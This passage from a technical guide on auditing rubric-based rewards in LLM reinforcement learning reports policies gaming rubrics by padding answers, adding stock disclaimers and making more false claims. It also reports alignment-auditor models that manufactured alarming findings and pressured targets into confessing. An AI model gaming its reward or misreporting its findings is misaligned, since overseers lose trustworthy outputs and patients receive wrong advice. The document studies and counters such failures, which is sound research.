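The second comparison provides that other standard. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared responses from the starting model with responses from the policy trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

These two percentages don't show how often the preference changed on the same prompt. The next table does, for the 432 prompts on which a majority of the panel chose a winner both times:

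| | Without the rubric: starting model | Without the rubric: trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric: starting model** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric: trained policy** | 304 | 69 |

On 304 prompts, or 70%, the panel preferred the trained policy when it had the rubric and the starting model when it did not. The opposite happened on only 8. When the researchers counted only unanimous choices, the figures were 195 and 1 out of 255.

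In the comparison without the rubric, each judge also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges reported the same pattern of better completeness and lower overall quality.

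A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strong judge in science came closest to a tie, but the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

### What the rubrics reward

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something carried only 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could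 be wrong or padded.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied, counted by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see how this relates to the rubric, the researchers compared different checkpoints' responses to the same prompt. They subtracted each prompt's average first, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many false claims, which would hide the relationship. These are the resulting correlations:

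| | Presence criteria satisfied | Absence criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 | about 0 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | about 0 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | about 0 | −0.12 |

Responses that satisfied more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The main problem seems to be that these responses make more claims. At the same error rate, a response with three times as many claims gives the patient three times as many false statements.

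This evidence is correlational. Length, claims and rubric scores all change during training, so they would correlate even if none caused the others. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric to see whether the damage disappeared. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, and found the same kind of reversal on only 33% of prompts. But they used the same policy, trained on the original rubrics, and the prompts were different.

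Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did change the reward. They used the same starting model, medical prompts from the same collection and the same instructions for the rubric-free judge, but a different training judge. A policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward beat its starting model in only 3.1% of comparisons. When the reward also measured the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, the policy won 68.0%, and its responses averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195. This is good evidence that missing penalties help cause the damage.

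The balance of weights matters less than one might infer from Mahmoud and colleagues' figures. When Ryu and colleagues increased the weight of the rubrics' existing absence criteria, the policy still won only 8.5% of comparisons. Those criteria forbid particular mistakes, so increasing their weight doesn't discourage other mistakes.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum itself. When the reward adds up criteria separately, a policy can miss the most important advice and recover the points by mentioning easier things. In the experiments, a medical policy based on Qwen3-4B started at 54.1 on physician-written criteria that were not part of its reward. These are the averages after training, over three runs each:

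| Change to the reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary weighted sum) | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, but each group earns credit only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, but one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Half the maximum response length | 27.1 |
| Different weights | 25.3 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the responses recovered almost none. An auditor looking for a rubric defect should therefore check how the criteria are combined as well as how they are worded.

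The same paper describes a test that needs no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A developer who saw these results before training would have good reason to expect training to go wrong.

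### How far to trust judges without a rubric

Judges have their own preferences, and length is the obvious concern here. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in 74% of decided comparisons, and in 57% when the summaries were about equally long. The preference varies by model and task. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored padded responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, though they warn against generalizing from it.

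Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the shorter answers, so a preference for long answers can't explain their result. A preference for short answers could explain it, and the instructions encouraged one. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. "Rubric-free" means only that the judges didn't see the rubric for the particular prompt. They still had five general criteria, which penalize padding much more than the training rubrics did.

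The choice of instructions can reverse the result. When Ryu and colleagues graded several of their policies again with a different rubric-free prompt, one policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't report the second prompt's results for the ordinary rubric reward, so we don't know whether its 3.1% win rate would have changed as much.

The choice of judge matters too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two rubric-free judges compared trained policies with their starting model. In medicine, the judges agreed: DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 65.7% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science they disagreed, with figures of 1.2% and 90.3% respectively. An auditor who used only one judge would have reached a confident conclusion about the science rubrics that the other contradicted.

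The medical finding is therefore better supported than the science one. For any new rubric, an auditor should use judges from at least two companies and two differently worded prompts. If the results conflict, experts should compare some of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

Some rubric defects don't depend on anyone's taste. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, so an honest response has to say so. A rubric that scores a made-up answer above an honest response is defective. This test can't detect padding or poor advice on questions that do have answers.

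### Deciding what to fix

The first comparison should be the one between the training judge and the panel, because people can settle its disagreements by checking the response against the criterion. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Collect responses to the same 300 prompts from the starting policy, a checkpoint midway through training and the latest checkpoint. Have the panel grade them against the rubric, and compute the exploitation rate for each of the two intervals.
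2. Have two people blindly label a sample of the verdicts that the whole panel rejected. If they agree with the panel, the training judge was wrong. If they keep disagreeing with each other about a criterion, treat its wording as a possible rubric defect, even though it first looked like a judge error.
3. Have the panel compare the starting and latest responses without the rubric, in both orders and with two different prompts. The panel's grades from the first step already show which response it prefers with the rubric.
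4. Ask experts to compare a few dozen pairs on which the preference reversed.

With three panel members and the whole rubric in each grading call, the first step takes 2,700 calls and the third takes 3,600. Grading the whole rubric at once is probably acceptable here, since grading the criteria one at a time changed the panel's agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

| Exploitation rate | Panel's preference without the rubric | Likely cause | What to do next |
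|---|---|---|---|
| low and steady | same as with the rubric | no fault found | have people read top-scoring responses, in case the panel shares the judge's mistakes |
| high or rising | same as with the rubric | judge error | replace or correct the judge |
| low and steady | reversed | rubric defect | revise the criteria, the weights or the formula |
| high or rising | reversed | judge error, possibly with a rubric defect | correct the judge first, then repeat the second comparison |

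There is no established threshold for a high rate. The 15% to 28% that Mahmoud and colleagues measured with the strong judge is a rough guide, but only for a unanimous panel and similar rubrics.

When both differences appear, the auditor can't attribute the whole decline in quality to the rubric, because the judge's errors also affected the policy. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one. The smaller decline is a better estimate of the rubric's share, although the strong judge made some mistakes too. Correcting the judge first also lets the developer test a new rubric. Otherwise the policy may keep exploiting the judge's errors, and the developer won't be able to tell whether the new criteria work.

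After correcting the judge, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the exploitation rate rose, train again for a while and repeat the second comparison. If that costs too much, the auditor can look for a rubric defect without any training. The starting policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the panel grades them against the rubric. The same panel then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring responses without using the rubric. If it often prefers the lower-scoring response, the rubric is the likely cause, because the training judge plays no part in this test. If the panel usually prefers the higher-scoring response, the result is less conclusive, because the starting policy rarely writes the long, padded answers that appear later in training.

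## Revising the rubric and testing the revision

Once the auditor knows why responses earned undeserved credit, the developer can revise the rubric. A revision can also do damage, because a criterion that stops one mistake may penalise good responses or open a new gap. The developer should therefore test every change on stored responses before training on it:

1. Group the abnormalities by cause. Twenty wrong credits may all come from one compound criterion.
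2. Choose the smallest change that addresses the cause.
3. Judge stored responses from early, middle and late in training under both the old and the new version.
4. Check the labelled cases that the old version got right, in case the new one gets them wrong.
5. Train only if the new version corrects the fault without breaking those cases.

Small changes are easier to test. If a developer rewrites ten criteria at once and the results improve, one harmful edit can go unnoticed among nine useful ones.

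### Matching the change to the cause

| What the audit found | Smallest change to try |
|---|---|
| The judge gives full credit when a response meets part of a criterion | Split the criterion into its parts |
| The judge credits content that a response only implies | Require an explicit statement, and say that paraphrases count |
| The judge accepts something close to the required item | Name the item and list the acceptable alternatives |
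| Verdicts are right, but responses contain more errors or padding | Add criteria that penalise errors and padding |
| Verdicts are right, but responses collect minor points and miss the main one | Change the weights, or give credit for a group of criteria only if a response meets all of them |
| People disagree about what a criterion means | Rewrite it or remove it |
| The judge makes mistakes on many clearly worded criteria | Replace the judge and leave the rubric alone |

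A developer who edits the rubric to compensate for a weak judge fills it with warnings about that judge's habits, which the next judge may take too literally. The opposite mistake is to switch to a stronger judge when the rubric has no penalties for errors and padding. The lack of these penalties was the main gap that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Changing the weights alone did little good in the experiments by Ryu and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

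### Revising the medical rubric

In the medical example, four responses give a time limit for seeing a doctor but no reason, and the judge wrongly credits one of them with criterion B. The developer can replace B with two criteria:

- **B1:** gives a time limit for seeing a doctor (weight 1.5)
- **B2:** explains why the patient should see a doctor within that time (weight 1.5)

Each response now gets 5 points for A, 1.5 for B1 and 4 for avoiding D, so its reward is 10.5 ÷ 14, or 0.75. All four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero, including the one that was falsely +1.73 before.

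The split works only if the judge scores B2 correctly. If the judge still wrongly credited one response with giving a reason, that response would score 0.857 while the others scored 0.75. Its advantage would again be +1.73, even though the mistake adds half as many points. The developer has to re-judge the responses to find out whether the split helped.

The split also changes what the rubric rewards, because a time limit without a reason used to earn nothing and now earns half the credit. If the developer thinks a time limit is useless without a reason, the software can award the 3 points only when the judge credits both parts. Each response then gets 0.643, as it should have under the old rubric, and the log still records a separate verdict on each part.

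The rubric also does not penalize telling the patient to stop taking a heart medicine, so a response that gives this advice can still earn 14/14. Suppose the developer adds criterion E, "advises the patient to stop a prescribed medicine", with a weight of −*w*. The dangerous response now earns 14 ÷ (14 + *w*), while each of the four incomplete but safe responses earns (10.5 + *w*) ÷ (14 + *w*).

| Weight of E | Dangerous response | Safe, incomplete responses |
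|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| −3 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| −5 | 0.737 | 0.816 |

The dangerous response scores lower only if *w* is more than 3.5. A developer who chose −3 because it looked like a serious penalty would still train the policy to prefer the dangerous response. E is also too broad, because a patient with an allergic reaction may need to stop a medicine at once. The test cases should include some such patients.

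### Testing the new version

When criterion B is split into B1 and B2, the labels for B don't always carry over to the new criteria. If people marked B as met, B1 and B2 are both met. If they marked it as not met, someone has to look again to see which part was missing.

Here is an invented result for 200 labelled verdicts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 150 | 4 |
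| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 16 |

Accuracy rises from 77% to 90%, but someone should still read the four new mistakes. If they all concern safety, the revision may be worse than the fault it corrects. If they look random, having the judge grade those cases again will show whether it is just inconsistent.

To test a repair to a rubric defect, the developer needs pairs of responses in which people chose the better one without seeing the rubric. The judge should give the better response the higher reward more often with the new rubric than with the old one. Labelled verdicts can't test this kind of repair, because the verdicts were already correct under the old rubric.

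The developer should write the revision using some of the cases and test it on others, because the new wording may fit only the cases used to write it. *MetaRubric* (2026), which trains in stages and adjusts the rubric between them, also keeps separate validation cases.

If the revision passes, a short training run can test it further. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write video scripts. They continued training from one checkpoint twice, once with the original rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric led to higher final scores for all three types of video, and the shared checkpoint rules out earlier training as the cause. The final comparison has to use a separate standard, such as human preferences or a panel that sees neither rubric.

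### Scores under different versions

Rewards from different versions of a rubric aren't directly comparable. The four safe responses in the medical example should earn 0.643 under the original rubric. They earn 0.750 after the split and 0.816 once the developer adds E with a weight of −5. A chart of the mean reward would show a 27% increase even though the responses were the same.

GRPO still works when the rubric changes, as long as the software grades every response in a group under the same version. Comparing scores over time is harder. To plot them as one continuous curve, the auditor has to re-judge old responses under the new version or new responses under the old one.

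For 300 prompts with one response from each of three checkpoints, re-judging B1 and B2 separately takes 1,800 calls. The old verdicts on the other criteria remain valid if each call covers only one criterion. If each call covers the whole rubric, the new wording may affect the other verdicts, so the judge has to grade every criterion again.

Tian and colleagues replace criteria without changing their number or maximum scores, so rewards stay on the same scale from 0 to 1. A harder criterion still lowers the reward for the same response. When they revise a rubric shared by many prompts, they also re-judge a fixed set of responses and reject the revision if the mean reward changes too much.

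A new judge causes the same problem as a new rubric. At the education company MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the product had not gotten worse.

### How MagicSchool revised 21 rubrics

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses 21 judges to monitor its product. Each judge has its own rubric, and they look for particular failures such as excessive praise or a mishandled safety risk. Their scores are not used as training rewards. Analysts read what the judges flag, and most of the flags were false. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that a second model re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months and did not confirm 94% of them.

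The team ran many of the judges several times and flagged a response only if every run failed it. It also chose a judge model for each rubric separately and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted.

An old rule failed a response for excessive praise if it contained three praising phrases close together. It also failed responses from teachers' tools that praised specific strengths in a student's work and then corrected its mistakes. The new rule fails a response only if the judge can quote the praise, the problem is obvious on a careful first reading, and praise dominates the response. The threshold is now five phrases, and reaching it is not enough on its own to fail a response.

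The team used two sets of artificial cases to check that the softer rubrics still caught serious problems. One had 2,482 responses, most of them acceptable, to difficult but realistic requests. The other had 570 responses, each with an obvious, severe failure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
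| Severe failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The severe cases affected which revisions the team accepted. In one, a student says everything is falling apart and asks an academic question, and the AI answers only the question. The team rejected a new version of the student-safety rubric because it passed this response. A single miss like this might not have been noticeable in the average catch rate.

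Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their results. They tuned the rubrics on the same cases they used to report the results. They checked the old flags with fixed rules and human review but checked all the new ones by hand, so the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable. They also changed the judges, the rubrics and the number of runs at the same time, although their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most.

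Catching every severe case is weaker evidence when there are few of them. The smallest set had 12 cases, and 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). With 79 out of 79, that lower bound rises to 95.4%. Raising it to 99% would take about 370 cases without a miss. These figures don't cover moderate failures, which the team left out of the severe set.

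A developer can't copy MagicSchool's changes directly into a reward. MagicSchool lets doubtful cases pass to save analysts' time, but in training a doubtful pass is undeserved credit. The equivalent rule for a reward would credit a positive criterion only if every run marks it as met. If a judge wrongly credits a criterion in 20% of runs, at random, all three of three runs would make that error only 0.8% of the time. But a criterion that is met, and that the judge credits in 95% of runs, would get credit only 86% of the time. For a criterion with a negative weight, the response would escape the penalty only if every run agreed that it avoids the fault.

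MagicSchool also merged the items on its checklists. Any one of those items could fail a response, so each extra item was another chance for a false alarm. The advice to split criterion B still holds for a weighted rubric, where a wrong verdict on one item changes the score only by that item's weight.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for gaps before a policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models attack each rubric and repair it in a loop:

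1. An attacker writes a response that should get full marks despite a serious defect.
2. The judge grades it. If it doesn't get full marks, the attack has failed.
3. A separate model checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The judge grades the response again. The revision stands only if the response now loses credit and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

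The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In a simple example, the original rubric asks only for the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check on the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better:

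| How the rubric was made | Better response scored higher |
|---|---|
| One request to a language model | 70.1% |
| Attacker only describes possible defects | 71.7% |
| Responses without deliberate or confirmed defects | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Describing defects without writing a response helped little. On one set of difficult chat questions, it lowered the result from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because the repairs guarded against imaginary faults and penalised good answers. The full method didn't work by adding many criteria, as the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

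When the researchers trained three small models on 2,000 prompts, the repaired rubrics also produced the best policies in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points. GPT-4.1 graded all these tests, so they didn't measure whether people would prefer the new policies.

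The rule for accepting a repair could allow a criterion that no response can meet, since that would also deny the attack credit. Only the reviewing model would prevent this. A developer using this method should therefore grade a few good responses under each new version, along with every earlier successful attack. This also guards against mistakes by the model that confirms defects, which the researchers name as a limitation.

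*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares versions of a rubric on artificial response pairs and discourages unnecessary criteria. It has a similar weakness, because the model comparing the versions may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code.

### Building criteria from observed errors

A developer who already has a collection of bad responses has less need to invent them. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built rubrics from failed attempts at mathematics, programming and chemical engineering problems. A language model read each failed attempt, along with the correct solution if one was available, and described what had gone wrong. Each rubric entry has a keyword, a short description of the error and instructions for recognising it.

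The rubrics in the first experiment had about 250 entries, far too many to apply one by one. The judge first picks the keywords relevant to a new solution, then checks only the entries under those keywords. If any entry applies, the judge marks the solution as wrong.

This made the judge better at recognising wrong solutions but also more likely to reject correct ones, because some errors in the reasoning don't affect the final answer. In training, the trade seemed worthwhile. Here are the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy on 340 mathematics problems:

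| Reward | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| Judge without a rubric | 10.5% |
| Judge with the error rubric | 15.2% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 16.1% |

Training with the error rubric came close to training with the real answer key while using less than a fifth as many known answers. But Weir and colleagues report the best result at any point in training, and someone without an answer key couldn't have picked that checkpoint. The rubric also worked best with an added penalty for very short reasoning, and that penalty may explain part of the gain. In programming, the policy trained with the rubric solved two of 80 problems (2.5%), and the one trained with the plain judge solved none.

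The method suits an auditor who has labelled failures from a training log. It would need adapting for medical advice, where one error rarely makes the whole answer worthless. There, the entries could become criteria with negative weights instead of causing automatic failure.

### Learning a rubric from a reward model

ARGO, a method from OpenAI, starts from an existing reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a language model to write rubrics that make a judge agree with a reward model trained on human preferences. For each pair of responses, they compare the two models' probabilities that response 1 is better:

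**loss = average KL divergence between the reward model's probabilities and the judge's**

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the reward model gives response 1 an 80% chance of being better and the judge gives it the same chance, the loss is zero. If the judge gives it 50%, the loss is 0.19, and if the judge gives it 20%, the loss is 0.83. The loss doesn't depend on which response is actually better, so a rubric that reproduces the reward model's mistakes scores well.

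The published rubrics show this happening. One rubric, learned from the preferences of a general group of users, describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" are present. It also rewards accepting the user's premise and penalises excessive caution. A policy trained on this rubric could learn to give wrong answers confidently. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model preferred a more attractive page whose buttons didn't work.

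ARGO is therefore better suited to inspecting a reward model than to repairing a rubric. An auditor can read the learned rubric and see preferences that were hidden in the model's weights. The rubric is still an incomplete picture, since accuracy in the general group reached about 76%. Sodhi and colleagues say it's unclear whether editing an unwanted preference out of a learned rubric leads to a better policy.

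The experiments suggest keeping repairs to a rubric simple. Early rubrics for a second group of users had many override rules, such as a cap on the total score after a formatting mistake. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and agreed better with the reward model, apparently because the overrides were easy for the judge to misapply.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Some methods change the reward throughout training. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, keeps the rubric's wording but makes it a less predictable target. At each training step, the method drops a random subset of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses in a group so that their rewards are comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the log contains every verdict and the method needs no extra calls.

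If the software drops each criterion half the time, a response that leads its group only because of a wrong credit on one criterion loses that lead in half of the steps. A response that is better on three separate criteria loses its lead only when all three are dropped, which happens in one step in eight. Dropout therefore weakens a lead based on one criterion more than a lead based on several. It also weakens deserved credit as much as wrong credit. The researchers offer this explanation only as an intuition.

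These are averages over steps 400 to 600 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, on prompts it was not trained on. Credit is "undeserved" if the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not.

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: undeserved credit | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
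| Science: stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science: undeserved credit | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best overall. At 60%, the medical score fell to 27.7%, below the run without dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer. A competing method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ scored lower, at 27.0%, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

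Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. In medicine, the best scores during training were almost the same with and without it. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

Most of these figures come from single runs. In the one setting that was repeated, dropping half the criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter medical policy's score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but a second run reached only 23.1%. This variation makes the small medical gains less convincing than the large science gains.

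Dropping single criteria does little when several criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each half the time removes all three in only one step out of eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the disappointing second run. Compared with the first run, grouping scored 1.1 or 0.3 points lower, depending on which of the two grouping runs we use.

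Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks, so it doesn't fix a defective rubric. It also drops safety criteria, so in the medical example a false dose would go unpunished whenever the software left out D. The researchers mention exempting criteria that must always count, but they didn't test this.

### Adding and replacing criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does add missing criteria. Before the policy is updated, another language model compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt. In each pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model or the policy at the previous step. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per prompt.

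Some of the new criteria address common gaps. For example, one penalises padding by requiring that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". A rubric writer may not think to include this until a policy starts writing long lists.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with human-written rubrics and various additions. These are its win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Rubric | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
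|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria from pairs (starting model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing pairs worked better than examining one response at a time, probably because a difference between two responses is easier to see than a fault in one. But in the version that uses the previous step, the gain from comparing pairs falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the improvement, despite the new criteria against padding.

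Rezaei and colleagues added new criteria to the reward without first testing them on labelled cases. An audit log has to store the exact criteria used at every step, because the same prompt may have a different rubric each time it comes up. The researchers tracked progress on separate prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics, which is good practice for any method that changes the reward.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which revises rubrics for AI agents, checks new criteria before adopting them. Tian and colleagues are more selective about what they change, replacing a criterion only when all eight responses in a group get full marks on it, since it then has no effect on the advantages. A language model proposes up to three replacements, and the judge grades the same eight responses again before the policy learns from them.

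The replacement criteria either rewarded a good quality or penalised a flaw seen in the responses. Compared with a fixed rubric, rewarding good qualities raised script scores by 2.0 points out of 100, and penalising flaws raised them by 3.8. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the final scripts, but people also preferred the policy trained with penalties. In 60 blind comparisons, a majority chose that policy in 38 and the one trained with the fixed rubric in 13.

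A criterion that every response satisfies should not always be replaced. None of the four medical responses states a false dose, so D would be a candidate for replacement, but without it the policy would face no penalty if it started inventing doses. B would also look fully satisfied if the judge wrongly credited every response that says "within 48 hours, without fail", and the right remedy would be to correct the verdicts. Someone should label a few of a criterion's verdicts before removing it, and safety criteria should stay. For the rest, *When the Critic Falls Behind* offers a compromise in which a criterion becomes inactive when the failure disappears and returns if the failure does.

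### Changing the form of the reward

Sometimes rewording the rubric doesn't help, because the reward measures the wrong thing. Anthropic had this problem when it trained models to audit other models by talking to them and trying to uncover hidden, unwanted behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a yes-or-no reward for investigating targets whose instructions contained a planted behaviour.

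Both failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Some pressured the target into confessing. Judging more accurately how alarming a report sounds would not have solved this, since the reports were alarming.

The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also added targets with nothing to find, so that an auditor that always raised an alarm would sometimes be wrong. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Haiku also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It mostly used controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another to see how the target responded.

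Rosu and Wang found that pairwise rewards were more robust and that the harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms low. Both changes can be adapted to a rubric. A medical rubric that rewards warnings needs some prompts from patients who have nothing to worry about and a criterion that penalises unnecessary alarm. Pairwise comparison is a bigger change, because the judge no longer gives a verdict on each criterion unless the developer asks for one. The log then has to include both responses, the order in which the judge saw them and its reasons for the choice.
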